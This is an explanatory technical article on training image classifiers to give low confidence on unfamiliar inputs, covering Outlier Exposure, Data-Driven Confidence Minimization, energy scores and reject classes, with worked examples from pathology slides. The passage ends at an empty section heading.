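# Training classifiers to be unsure on unfamiliar inputs: confidence minimisation and the evidence for it

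## What a classifier needs in order to abstain

Confidence minimisation trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, to give low-confidence answers on unfamiliar inputs. Engineers train the model to classify ordinary examples correctly and, on a second set of examples, to spread its probability almost evenly over the classes. If the deployed model later gives a similarly even spread for a new input, the system can abstain by withholding the prediction and passing the case to a person.

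Suppose a company trains a classifier to find tumour tissue in microscope images from some hospitals, and another hospital starts to use it. The error rate goes up because the new hospital prepares its slides differently and sees different patients. An unnecessary referral takes a few minutes of a pathologist's time, while a confident "no tumour" on a slide that contains one may delay the patient's treatment by months. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, call a model conservative if it can refrain from predicting when it is likely to be wrong. Such a model makes fewer confident errors but causes some unnecessary referrals.

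The drop in accuracy can be large. Choi and colleagues tested a standard classifier on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from five hospitals. It was right on 81.5% of images from the three hospitals in its training data and on 63.1% of images from the other two, though results varied considerably between training runs. Some of the gap may also arise because some slides are inherently harder to classify. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes Camelyon17, discusses this as a general problem with such comparisons. Larger models have not solved the problem of unfamiliar hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten large networks pretrained on tissue images and found that all of them strongly encode which medical centre an image came from. It traced the models' mistakes about cancer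 type to images of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 such models, which found that none was fully robust.

### Class probabilities and confidence

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

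Take a classifier with three classes: tumour, inflamed tissue and normal tissue.

| Logits (tumour, inflamed, normal) | Probabilities | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.002 | 0.98 |

Confidence is the largest of the class probabilities, which papers call the maximum softmax probability. With three classes, it cannot fall below one third. The predicted class is "tumour" in every row, but a system that requires a confidence of at least 0.8 would abstain on the second slide. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 100 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities for tumour, inflamed and normal always add up to one, even when the input is a photograph of a car park.

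Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. If the first slide does show a tumour, its loss is 0.17; if it shows normal tissue, the loss is about 3.2. Because the average includes only training examples, two networks that agree on every training slide have the same loss, even if they differ completely on the car park. A network's behaviour far from its training data depends on its architecture and on the features it happened to learn.

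*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common architecture typically becomes very confident on inputs far enough from its training data. ReLUs are units that pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear inside each one. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading logits change at the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit. In the third row of the table, the gaps are twice those in the first, and confidence is already 0.98. Pixel values have a limited range, so no image lies arbitrarily far out, but ordinary training does nothing to lower confidence in that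 direction.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause trouble even when they are not far from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs and then shown an airplane. It has learned features that separate cats from dogs, and if the airplane has some of the dog-like ones, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. The network had not needed the features that set dogs apart to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. Its internal features for dogs therefore overlapped heavily with those for cats, and an out-of-distribution detector that used them did barely better than chance.

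### Two reasons to abstain

Most classifiers rely on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). A semantic shift introduces a class absent from training, such as airplanes, so every label the model can give is wrong. A covariate shift changes how the inputs look but leaves the labels valid, as a new staining procedure does. OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data are called near-OOD. To test a classifier on them, researchers typically train it on half the classes of one dataset and use the other half as the unfamiliar inputs.

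Research on abstention covers two main tasks. OOD detection aims to flag inputs from outside the training distribution, which in most papers means inputs from a new class. Selective classification, which some authors call failure prediction or misclassification detection, deals with inputs that all have a valid label and aims to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Choi and colleagues divide inputs into known and unknown in both tasks, but "unknown" refers to inputs from novel classes in OOD detection and to inputs the model misclassifies in selective classification.

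*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) distinguishes inputs that are unfamiliar from inputs the classifier gets wrong. A classifier may label an OOD input correctly, in which case a monitor that rejects the input discards a correct answer. It may also mislabel an ID input, and a monitor that accepts everything familiar will miss the error. The slide from the new hospital has a valid label, since it either shows tumour or does not. The hospital therefore needs selective classification under covariate shift. A perfect detector of foreign slides would solve its problem only by referring every slide from that hospital.

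Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, illustrate the conflict with two classes on a line, each with a bell-shaped distribution of the same width. If the centres are at −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1 and equal numbers in each class, an input at 0 lies where training data are plentiful, but it is equally likely to belong to either class. An input at 6 belongs to the right-hand class with a probability above 0.9999, provided it belongs to either. But training data are about 300,000 times sparser at 6 than at 0, so if inputs from outside both classes occur there at all, this one is far more likely to be one of them. A threshold on class probability rejects the input at 0 and accepts the one at 6, while a threshold on training density does the reverse.

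Zhu and colleagues also state the best possible rule for each task. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $c$. To guard against misclassification, the system should answer only if the true probability of the likeliest class is at least $1 - c$, which is 0.9 when $c = 0.1$. To guard against OOD inputs, it should compare how probable the input is under the training distribution with how probable it is under the outlier distribution, weighting each by how often inputs come from that distribution. The second rule requires the outlier distribution, which nobody has in advance. This is why the choice of the second set of training examples matters so much in confidence minimisation.

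### Measuring abstention

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 slides, answers 800 and refers the rest. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, is 80%. If 24 of the 800 answers are wrong, its selective risk is 3% and its selective accuracy is 97%. A stricter threshold usually raises accuracy but lowers coverage, so papers report accuracy at a fixed coverage, coverage at a fixed accuracy, or the area under the curve that relates the two. For test sets that also contain out-of-distribution inputs, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) computes coverage over the in-distribution inputs alone and counts each accepted out-of-distribution input as an error.

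A classifier is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives at 40% confidence, 40% should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Good calibration does not guarantee useful abstention. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which answers to withhold. Zhu and colleagues observed a milder version of this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy, cut one network's calibration error from 14.98% to 5.66%, but the network did not get better at ranking right answers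 above wrong ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ranking ability. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) explain it as the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Random scoring gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't require a threshold or account for how rare the anomalies are. It falls sharply on near-OOD tests. Choi and colleagues report 90.7% for plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, averaged over four unrelated image collections. With five of the ten classes as training data and the other five as unknowns, the figure was 75.7%, though on a different network.

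FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%, but papers differ on which class is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues, treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the system wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Other papers, including *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), treat ID as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 ID slides at the threshold where it catches 95 of 100 OOD slides, and accepts 40 of the OOD slides at the looser threshold where it accepts 950 of the ID slides. Its FPR95 is 20% under the first convention and 40% under the second. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found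 studies that cite one another and switch between the two conventions without comment. Li, Lu and colleagues use the second, so the average FPR95 above 60% that they report for scores based on a classifier's logits means that most OOD inputs were accepted. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Experiments using these measures show the conflict between the two tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Outlier Exposure, which minimises confidence on a large collection of outliers kept separate from the training distribution. On CIFAR-100 it raised the AUROC for OOD detection from 73.1% to 87.9%. Zhu and colleagues trained networks with the same method and measured how well confidence separated correct from incorrect answers on CIFAR-100's own classes. The AUROC for this task fell from 84.91% to 83.81% on one network and from 88.50% to 86.36% on another. These losses are small compared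 with the gain, but they make the method worse for anyone mainly concerned with ordinary mistakes. Zhu and colleagues attribute them to training the network to separate ID from OOD inputs, which brings the confidence of right and wrong ID answers closer together.

Li, Sha and colleagues found a similar trade-off with CutMix, which trains on images patched together from others. It improved OOD detection but worsened the ranking of the classifier's own errors. They propose two scores, each with its own threshold, one for foreign inputs and one for doubtful answers. The second score clearly helped when the foreign inputs were far from the training data, but helped only marginally on near-OOD inputs.

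*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that researchers justify out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as protection against wrong predictions, but then score detectors on how well they identify outliers, whether or not the classifier's prediction was wrong. This scoring can make a detector look worse than it is. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) found that every detector tested separated OOD inputs much better from correctly classified in-distribution inputs than from misclassified ones. Many of the false alarms were therefore misclassified inputs that a user would want flagged.

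### Noise in the data and lack of data

A classifier may give several classes similar probabilities for either of two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data. For example, a blurred slide may fit two diagnoses equally well, and training on more slides will not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine which model is right, and it shrinks as data accumulate.

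One way to tell them apart is to train several models and look at whether they agree. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread; for two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class has all the probability, to 1 bit for an even split. The entropy of the averaged prediction then breaks into two parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{average entropy of the single models} + \text{disagreement between them}$$

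If two models both predict 50/50, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of that is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the models' disagreement. The averaged prediction has a confidence of 0.5 both times, so the two cases cannot be distinguished by confidence alone.

The difference matters for OOD detection because familiar inputs can be noisy too. Li, Lu and colleagues looked at ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several of the collection's 1,000 classes. Classifiers are rightly unsure which label applies. Measures of that uncertainty separated these familiar photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

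Li, Lu and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is not a principled signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs, although many researchers have treated it as one. It measures doubt about which of the known labels fits. That doubt would vanish with unlimited training data, but a cat-dog classifier would still encounter airplanes. To test this, they trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that explicitly estimated its epistemic uncertainty. As they added training data, its OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary model with no such estimate.

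## Adding a loss that lowers confidence

To lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, engineers add another loss to cross-entropy. They compute it on the second set of examples, called the uncertainty dataset, and train the network to lower both losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{train}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\in D_{\text{unc}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log f_k(x')\Big]$$

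Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, $C$ is the number of classes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a dataset. The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy on labelled data. The right-hand term, the confidence loss, is the cross-entropy to a uniform target, which gives every class probability $1/C$. It needs no labels, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

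For the three tissue slides in the earlier table, the confidence loss would be 1.84, 1.11 and 3.35. With three classes, its lowest possible value is $\ln 3$, about 1.10, which a network reaches only when it gives every class the same probability. The excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Some papers use the KL divergence as the loss and others use the cross-entropy, but the two differ by a constant, so they train the network identically.

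Most of the loss comes from the classes with the smallest probabilities. On the third slide, the 0.2% for normal tissue contributes 2.0 of the 3.35, while the 98% for tumour contributes less than 0.01. Confidence does not reflect those small probabilities, so it is not the best suspicion score for a network trained this way. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution instead. On CIFAR-100, this lowered FPR95 (here the share of known images wrongly flagged) from 38.5% to 33.3%.

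### From 2017 to the present

In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) introduced the loss under this name for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They credit two other 2017 papers with minimising a similar term for different purposes. They chose the loss's weight separately for each outlier dataset, from values between 0 and 2, using 1,000 of its images, which assumes some access to the kind of outlier the system will meet. They also trained a generator to produce outliers because real ones are hard to collect.

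A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the loss in Outlier Exposure but used real outliers instead of generated ones. They fixed $\lambda$ before testing and did not adjust it to any test set. They note that if some classes are much more common than others, the target could be the class frequencies instead of the uniform distribution, though the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

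Choi and colleagues proposed Data-Driven Confidence Minimization (DCM) in 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. DCM again uses the same loss and the same value of $\lambda$, but it changes the uncertainty dataset, which should resemble the unknown inputs expected after deployment. For OOD detection, they use unlabelled images from the deployment setting, such as unannotated slides from the new hospital, and these include both known and unknown inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues had carefully removed known images from their outliers. Choi and colleagues argue that this filtering is unnecessary, and they devote most of their theory to defending that claim.

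Researchers still use the loss in its original form. For example, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies it to a plant disease classifier. In *AOE* (2026), Wan, Jiang and colleagues argue that a uniform target softens predictions on outliers too much, and they replace it with an adjustable one.

### How the two losses settle

Training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. For cross-entropy, this is simply the network's probabilities minus the target. Write $s$ for the network's probabilities on some input and $p$ for the true label distribution, which puts all its weight on one class when the label is certain. If the input is subject to both losses, the gradients cancel at the optimum:

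$$(s - p) + \lambda\Big(s - \frac{1}{C}\Big) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{p + \lambda/C}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose the first tissue slide, which has a predicted tumour probability of 0.84, does show a tumour and appears in both datasets, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The classification loss pushes the tumour logit up with a strength of 0.16, while the confidence loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.26. The probability falls until it reaches 0.78, where both pushes have a strength of 0.22. A slide that appears only in the uncertainty dataset gets no push from the classification loss, so its loss is lowest when every class has probability $1/C$.

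The table gives the optimal confidence for inputs with certain labels. Both losses apply to "known" inputs, and only the confidence loss applies to "unknown" inputs.

| $\lambda$ | Known, 10 classes | Unknown, 10 classes | Known, 100 classes | Unknown, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

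This is why known examples in the uncertainty dataset need not ruin training. Choi and colleagues say the confidence loss's effect on these examples is "cancelled out" by the classification loss. The algebra shows that the cancellation is only partial, since confidence drops from 1 to 0.70. But the formula adds the same amount to every class and then rescales, so the most likely class doesn't change, and confidence stays well above that on unknown inputs.

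The formula also generalises to datasets of different composition. Let inputs of some kind make up a share $a$ of the training data and a share $b$ of the uncertainty dataset. A network flexible enough to treat each kind separately then has its optimum at

$$s = \frac{a\,p + \lambda b/C}{a + \lambda b}$$

In Choi and colleagues' main experiments, 5,000 of the 6,000 images in the uncertainty dataset were known. For known inputs, $b$ is therefore five sixths of $a$, and the optimal confidence with ten classes is 0.74 rather than 0.70. For inputs whose labels are certain, confidence depends only on the ratio $a/b$ and rises with it. Zhu and colleagues' rule for OOD inputs makes the same comparison, but uses the outlier distribution, which nobody has, where this objective uses the uncertainty dataset. Where both shares are zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the objective does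 not determine the classifier's output.

### A deliberate underestimate

If labels are certain and training has reached the optimum, such a network is right every time on these inputs, even though its confidence is only 0.70. Choi and colleagues prove that, for inputs in the training data or the uncertainty dataset, optimal confidence never exceeds the true probability of the most likely class. They compare the formula to Laplace smoothing, a statistical correction that adds imaginary observations to the real ones. Here the formula combines one real label with half an imaginary one, spread evenly over the classes. They argue that a lower bound is easier to achieve than calibration and suits abstention better, since a system that abstains only needs to rank inputs correctly. However, a system set to abstain below 0.8 would need a new threshold, or it would refer every case.

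Outlier Exposure avoids this built-in underestimate because its outliers exclude known inputs, but it can still harm calibration on familiar data. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 network with it, and expected calibration error on CIFAR-100's own test images rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 3.9% to 4.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues got the opposite result on a test set that was half OOD, where they counted every answer on an OOD image as wrong. A similar measure of calibration error fell from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100. Outlier Exposure removes much of the misplaced confidence on OOD images, so calibration looks better when those images are common and slightly worse when they are rare.

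### The separation theorem

Choi and colleagues also prove that if training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, every known example in the uncertainty dataset receives higher confidence than every unknown one, so a single confidence threshold separates them without error.

Suppose the final loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\varepsilon$. On a known input, the two losses combine into one cross-entropy whose target is the optimum above, $p_\lambda$. On an unknown input, the target is the uniform distribution $U$. Apart from constant weights, which the published proof leaves out, the excess loss is therefore the average of $KL(p_\lambda \,\|\, f)$ over known inputs plus the average of $KL(U \,\|\, f)$ over unknown ones. A KL divergence is never negative, so if the averages run over $N$ examples and stay below $\varepsilon$, no example has a divergence above $N\varepsilon$.

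Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on probabilities. It states that the total variation distance between two distributions, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, is at most $\sqrt{KL/2}$. The network's confidence on each example is thus within $\sqrt{N\varepsilon/2}$ of its optimal value. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, known examples have a confidence of at least $0.70 - \sqrt{N\varepsilon/2}$ and unknown ones at most $0.10 + \sqrt{N\varepsilon/2}$. These ranges do not meet as long as the square root is below 0.30. In general, the condition is

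$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{2N}\left(\frac{C-1}{(1+\lambda)\,C}\right)^2$$

The last step extends the result to new inputs by assuming that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its probabilities change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs. If the network's confidence on every known example exceeds its confidence on every unknown one by at least $\Delta$, the separation also holds for all inputs within $\Delta/2K$ of the examples.

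### How realistic the assumptions are

With ten classes, $\lambda = 0.5$ and the 6,000 images of the experiments, the excess loss has to be below about 0.00003. This is strict because the theorem allows no exceptions. If the network is at its optimum everywhere except on one unknown image, to which it gives a confidence of 0.70, the KL divergence for that image is 0.79. That adds 0.00013 to the average, or 0.00007 after weighting by $\lambda$, so one such image in 6,000 is enough to break the condition. Networks that miss the condition by a wide margin may still separate most inputs, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

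The proof also assumes that all known examples in the uncertainty dataset appear in the training set. In the experiments the two sets are disjoint, so only the confidence loss applies to known images in the uncertainty dataset. A network would therefore reach the lowest loss by memorising all 6,000 images in that dataset and giving each a uniform prediction. It would then distinguish training images from other images, and would be as unsure about cats in the uncertainty dataset as about airplanes, an unfamiliar class. Generalisation prevents this, because a network trained on thousands of labelled cats tends to respond to a new cat in the same way. Choi and colleagues randomly crop and flip the images in the uncertainty dataset to make memorising harder.

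Their results suggest that the problem is real. In one variant, they used the test images themselves as the uncertainty dataset, so training directly lowered confidence on known images that the classifier would later have to accept. With CIFAR-100 as training data and TinyImageNet, a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs, as the unknowns, the share of known images wrongly flagged rose from 7.8% to 16.3%. They attribute this increase to the lowered confidence on known images.

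Labels must also be free of noise. A blurred slide that is equally likely to show tumour or normal tissue has $p = (0.5, 0.5)$. In a two-class problem, the formula gives it a confidence of 0.5, the same as for an unknown input, so no confidence threshold can separate the two. With more classes, some gap remains, but it is smaller than for a clear slide.

Finally, known and unknown inputs must not overlap, and the guarantee weakens as they get closer. If a known and an unknown example lie a distance $d$ apart, their confidences can differ by at most $Kd$, so the neighbourhood $\Delta/2K$ can be at most $d/2$ wide. For near-OOD inputs, the theorem therefore covers little beyond the examples. Choi and colleagues note that when only a network's last layers are fine-tuned, distances can be measured between its internal features, which reflect meaning better than pixels do. This helps only when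 the features of known and unknown inputs differ, and in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiment the features for cats and dogs did not. On the near-OOD test that splits CIFAR-10's classes in half, DCM's FPR95 was still 66%, even though the uncertainty dataset included 500 images from the unknown classes.

### Inputs far from the uncertainty dataset

The theorem does not apply to unknown inputs that resemble nothing in the uncertainty dataset. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that DCM needs separate fine-tuning for each new test distribution. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether low confidence spreads to other unfamiliar inputs.

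Lee and colleagues trained one network on SVHN, photographs of house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and another on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers. The table gives the share of OOD images the networks detected at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. LSUN consists of photographs of scenes.

| Training data | Outliers in training | OOD test images | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
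|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |

The house-number network generalised almost perfectly to other outliers. The CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with house numbers as outliers, learned to detect them but became slightly worse at detecting other outliers. Lee and colleagues attributed this to training outliers that did not cover the other test sets. A network can lower its loss by learning any cue that marks the outliers it has been given, and a cue specific to house numbers does not help it recognise that a photograph of a bedroom is unfamiliar.

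Variety in the outliers makes this failure less likely. After Outlier Exposure to a broad collection of web photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues' house-number classifier also detected emojis as unfamiliar, although emojis are not natural images. However, when Li, Lu and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to TIN-597, a set of everyday photographs, detection improved on most collections of new classes but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look quite unlike photographs.

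They also found that under covariate shift, the exposed network's accuracy was more than 10% lower than an ordinary network's. They argue that training a network to be uncertain on a wide range of images makes it generalise less well to new conditions. This matters for the hospital example because a slide with an unusual stain is meant to lower the system's confidence only if its answer would be unreliable, and in this experiment the training made the answers themselves worse.

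### Schedule, weight and cost

Engineers usually add the confidence loss to a network that can already classify. Choi and colleagues pretrain on labelled data for 100 epochs, or passes, then fine-tune with both losses for ten short epochs, at a learning rate 100 times lower than the initial pretraining rate. Each fine-tuning step uses 32 labelled images and 64 from the uncertainty dataset. An epoch covers 9,000 labelled images and 18,000 from the uncertainty dataset, so each of that dataset's 6,000 images is used about 30 times during fine-tuning. Elsewhere they describe the ratio as one to one. The difference should matter little to the balance between the losses, because each loss is an average over its own images and $\lambda$ alone sets their relative weight. Choi and colleagues also report that the number of fine-tuning epochs made a negligible difference.

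The usual value of $\lambda$ comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who chose 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They tuned it on artificial outliers, such as images cut into patches and reshuffled, and looked for values that barely affected classification accuracy. Choi and colleagues used 0.5 throughout and found that other values hardly changed the AUROC. This is consistent with the loss's optimum, where a larger $\lambda$ lowers confidence on known inputs but keeps it above confidence on unknown ones, because AUROC depends only on that order. A very small $\lambda$ would in theory preserve the widest gap, but training would then do little to lower confidence on unknown inputs.

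Fine-tuning with DCM lowered accuracy on familiar images from 94.7% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.9% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues suggest using the fine-tuned network only to decide whether to abstain, and the original network to classify. The system then has to run two networks.

Training with both losses from the start gave contradictory results. For Hendrycks and colleagues it worked better than fine-tuning, with an error rate on CIFAR-10 of 4.26% instead of 5.27%, and 6.2% of known images wrongly flagged instead of 9.5%. For Choi and colleagues it detected OOD images about as well as fine-tuning did but lowered accuracy further, to about 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 68.6% on CIFAR-100. (The column headings in their table appear to be swapped, but their text and main results support this reading.) They explain that the two losses conflict on the known images in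 the uncertainty dataset, which makes the classes harder to learn. Outlier Exposure has no such images, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Repetition may also have contributed, because Choi and colleagues had to repeat the uncertainty dataset nearly seven times per epoch for 100 epochs to match the 40,000 training images.

Both groups fine-tune in their main experiments because it takes less computation. Training from scratch with DCM takes about twice the computation of ordinary training, and an engineer would have to repeat it for every new deployment setting. With fine-tuning, every setting can start from the same pretrained network.

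### Weight decay and label smoothing

Other common techniques also restrain overconfident networks, without any outliers. Weight decay penalises large weights, which tends to keep logits small. Label smoothing replaces each certain label with a target that reserves a share $\alpha$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all classes:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

With $\alpha = 1/3$, this is exactly the optimum for known inputs under both losses when $\lambda = 0.5$. But label smoothing lowers confidence on the labelled data, where it should stay high, and does nothing about unknown inputs. Lee and Cheon describe it as Outlier Exposure with familiar images as the outliers. In their experiments on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it made OOD detection worse at every strength they tried, even where it improved accuracy and calibration. *Towards Understanding Why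 Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) examines the similar harm label smoothing does to the ranking of a classifier's own errors.

Choi and colleagues compared weight decay and label smoothing with DCM on CIFAR-100, using four other image collections as the unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary network reached AUROCs between 67.1% and 77.7%. The best setting of weight decay for each collection raised these to between 71.5% and 81.9%. Label smoothing lowered them on all four collections, in one case from 67.1% to 55.1%. DCM reached between 98.7% and 99.7%, but it was the only method trained on images from those collections. Much of its lead may therefore come from the uncertainty dataset rather than the loss.

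## Other training targets: a reject class, energy and softer labels

A uniform target can make an ambiguous familiar input, like the blurred slide in the previous section, indistinguishable from an outlier. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same everywhere. For a photograph of the common side, the best possible answer is to give every country equal probability. If poker chips serve as the outliers, the confidence loss trains the network to give the same answer for them. No score based on the class probabilities can then distinguish a poker chip from the common side of a coin.

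### An extra class for outliers

One alternative is to give the network an additional output, a reject class, and label every outlier with it. Training then uses ordinary cross-entropy over $C+1$ classes. Let $q$ be the probability that an input came from the training data rather than from the outliers, and $p_k$ the true probability of class $k$ for an input from the training data. At the lowest loss, the outputs are

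$$f_k = q\,p_k \quad (k = 1,\dots,C), \qquad f_{C+1} = 1 - q$$

The uniform target leads to $f_k = q\,p_k + (1-q)/C$ instead, which is the earlier optimum with $q = a/(a+\lambda b)$. An engineer can use a reject class in two ways: take $q$ itself as the score, or take the largest of the first $C$ outputs, which is $q$ times the probability of the likeliest class. With 20 countries, the coin classifier would give these scores:

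| Input | $q$ | $q$ × likeliest class | Confidence with uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Both reject-class scores separate the common side from the chip. The product is high only when an input is familiar and its class is clear, so it depends less on the choice of outliers than $q$ does. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product as the safest option when nobody knows what inputs the system will encounter.

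### Energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it by using a different suspicion score, the free energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}$$

| Logits (tumour, inflamed, normal) | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | −3.17 |
| 8, 6, 5 | 0.84 | −8.17 |

Raising every logit by 5 lowers the energy by 5, and inputs with lower energy are treated as more familiar. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

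Engineers can compute the energy of any trained classifier without using outliers. But cross-entropy does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so ordinary training links energy to familiarity only indirectly, and results vary. When Liu and colleagues switched from confidence to energy on CIFAR-10, FPR95 (the share of OOD images accepted) fell from 51.0% to 33.0%. In Wan and colleagues' 2026 comparison, also on CIFAR-10, the same switch raised FPR95 from 48.2% to 61.3% on near-OOD images and from 31.7% to 41.7% on more distant ones.

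Energy fine-tuning sets the level deliberately. It adds a loss with two margins, $m_{\text{in}} < m_{\text{out}}$, to cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{train}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \in D_{\text{unc}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

Suppose the margins are −23 and −5. A familiar image with an energy of −11 then adds a penalty of 144, and an outlier at −7 adds 4. Familiar images below −23 and outliers above −5 add nothing. (Liu and colleagues appear to have swapped the candidate values for the two margins in print. With the printed values, an energy of −10 for every input would incur no penalty.)

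Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the optimal energy is $q\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{out}}$. It falls steadily as $q$ rises, so ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by $q$. The class probabilities stay at their true values $p_k$, because the network can reach the right energy by shifting all its logits by the same amount. Energy fine-tuning therefore avoids the underestimate of confidence on known inputs that comes with a uniform target.

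### When a binary classifier would do

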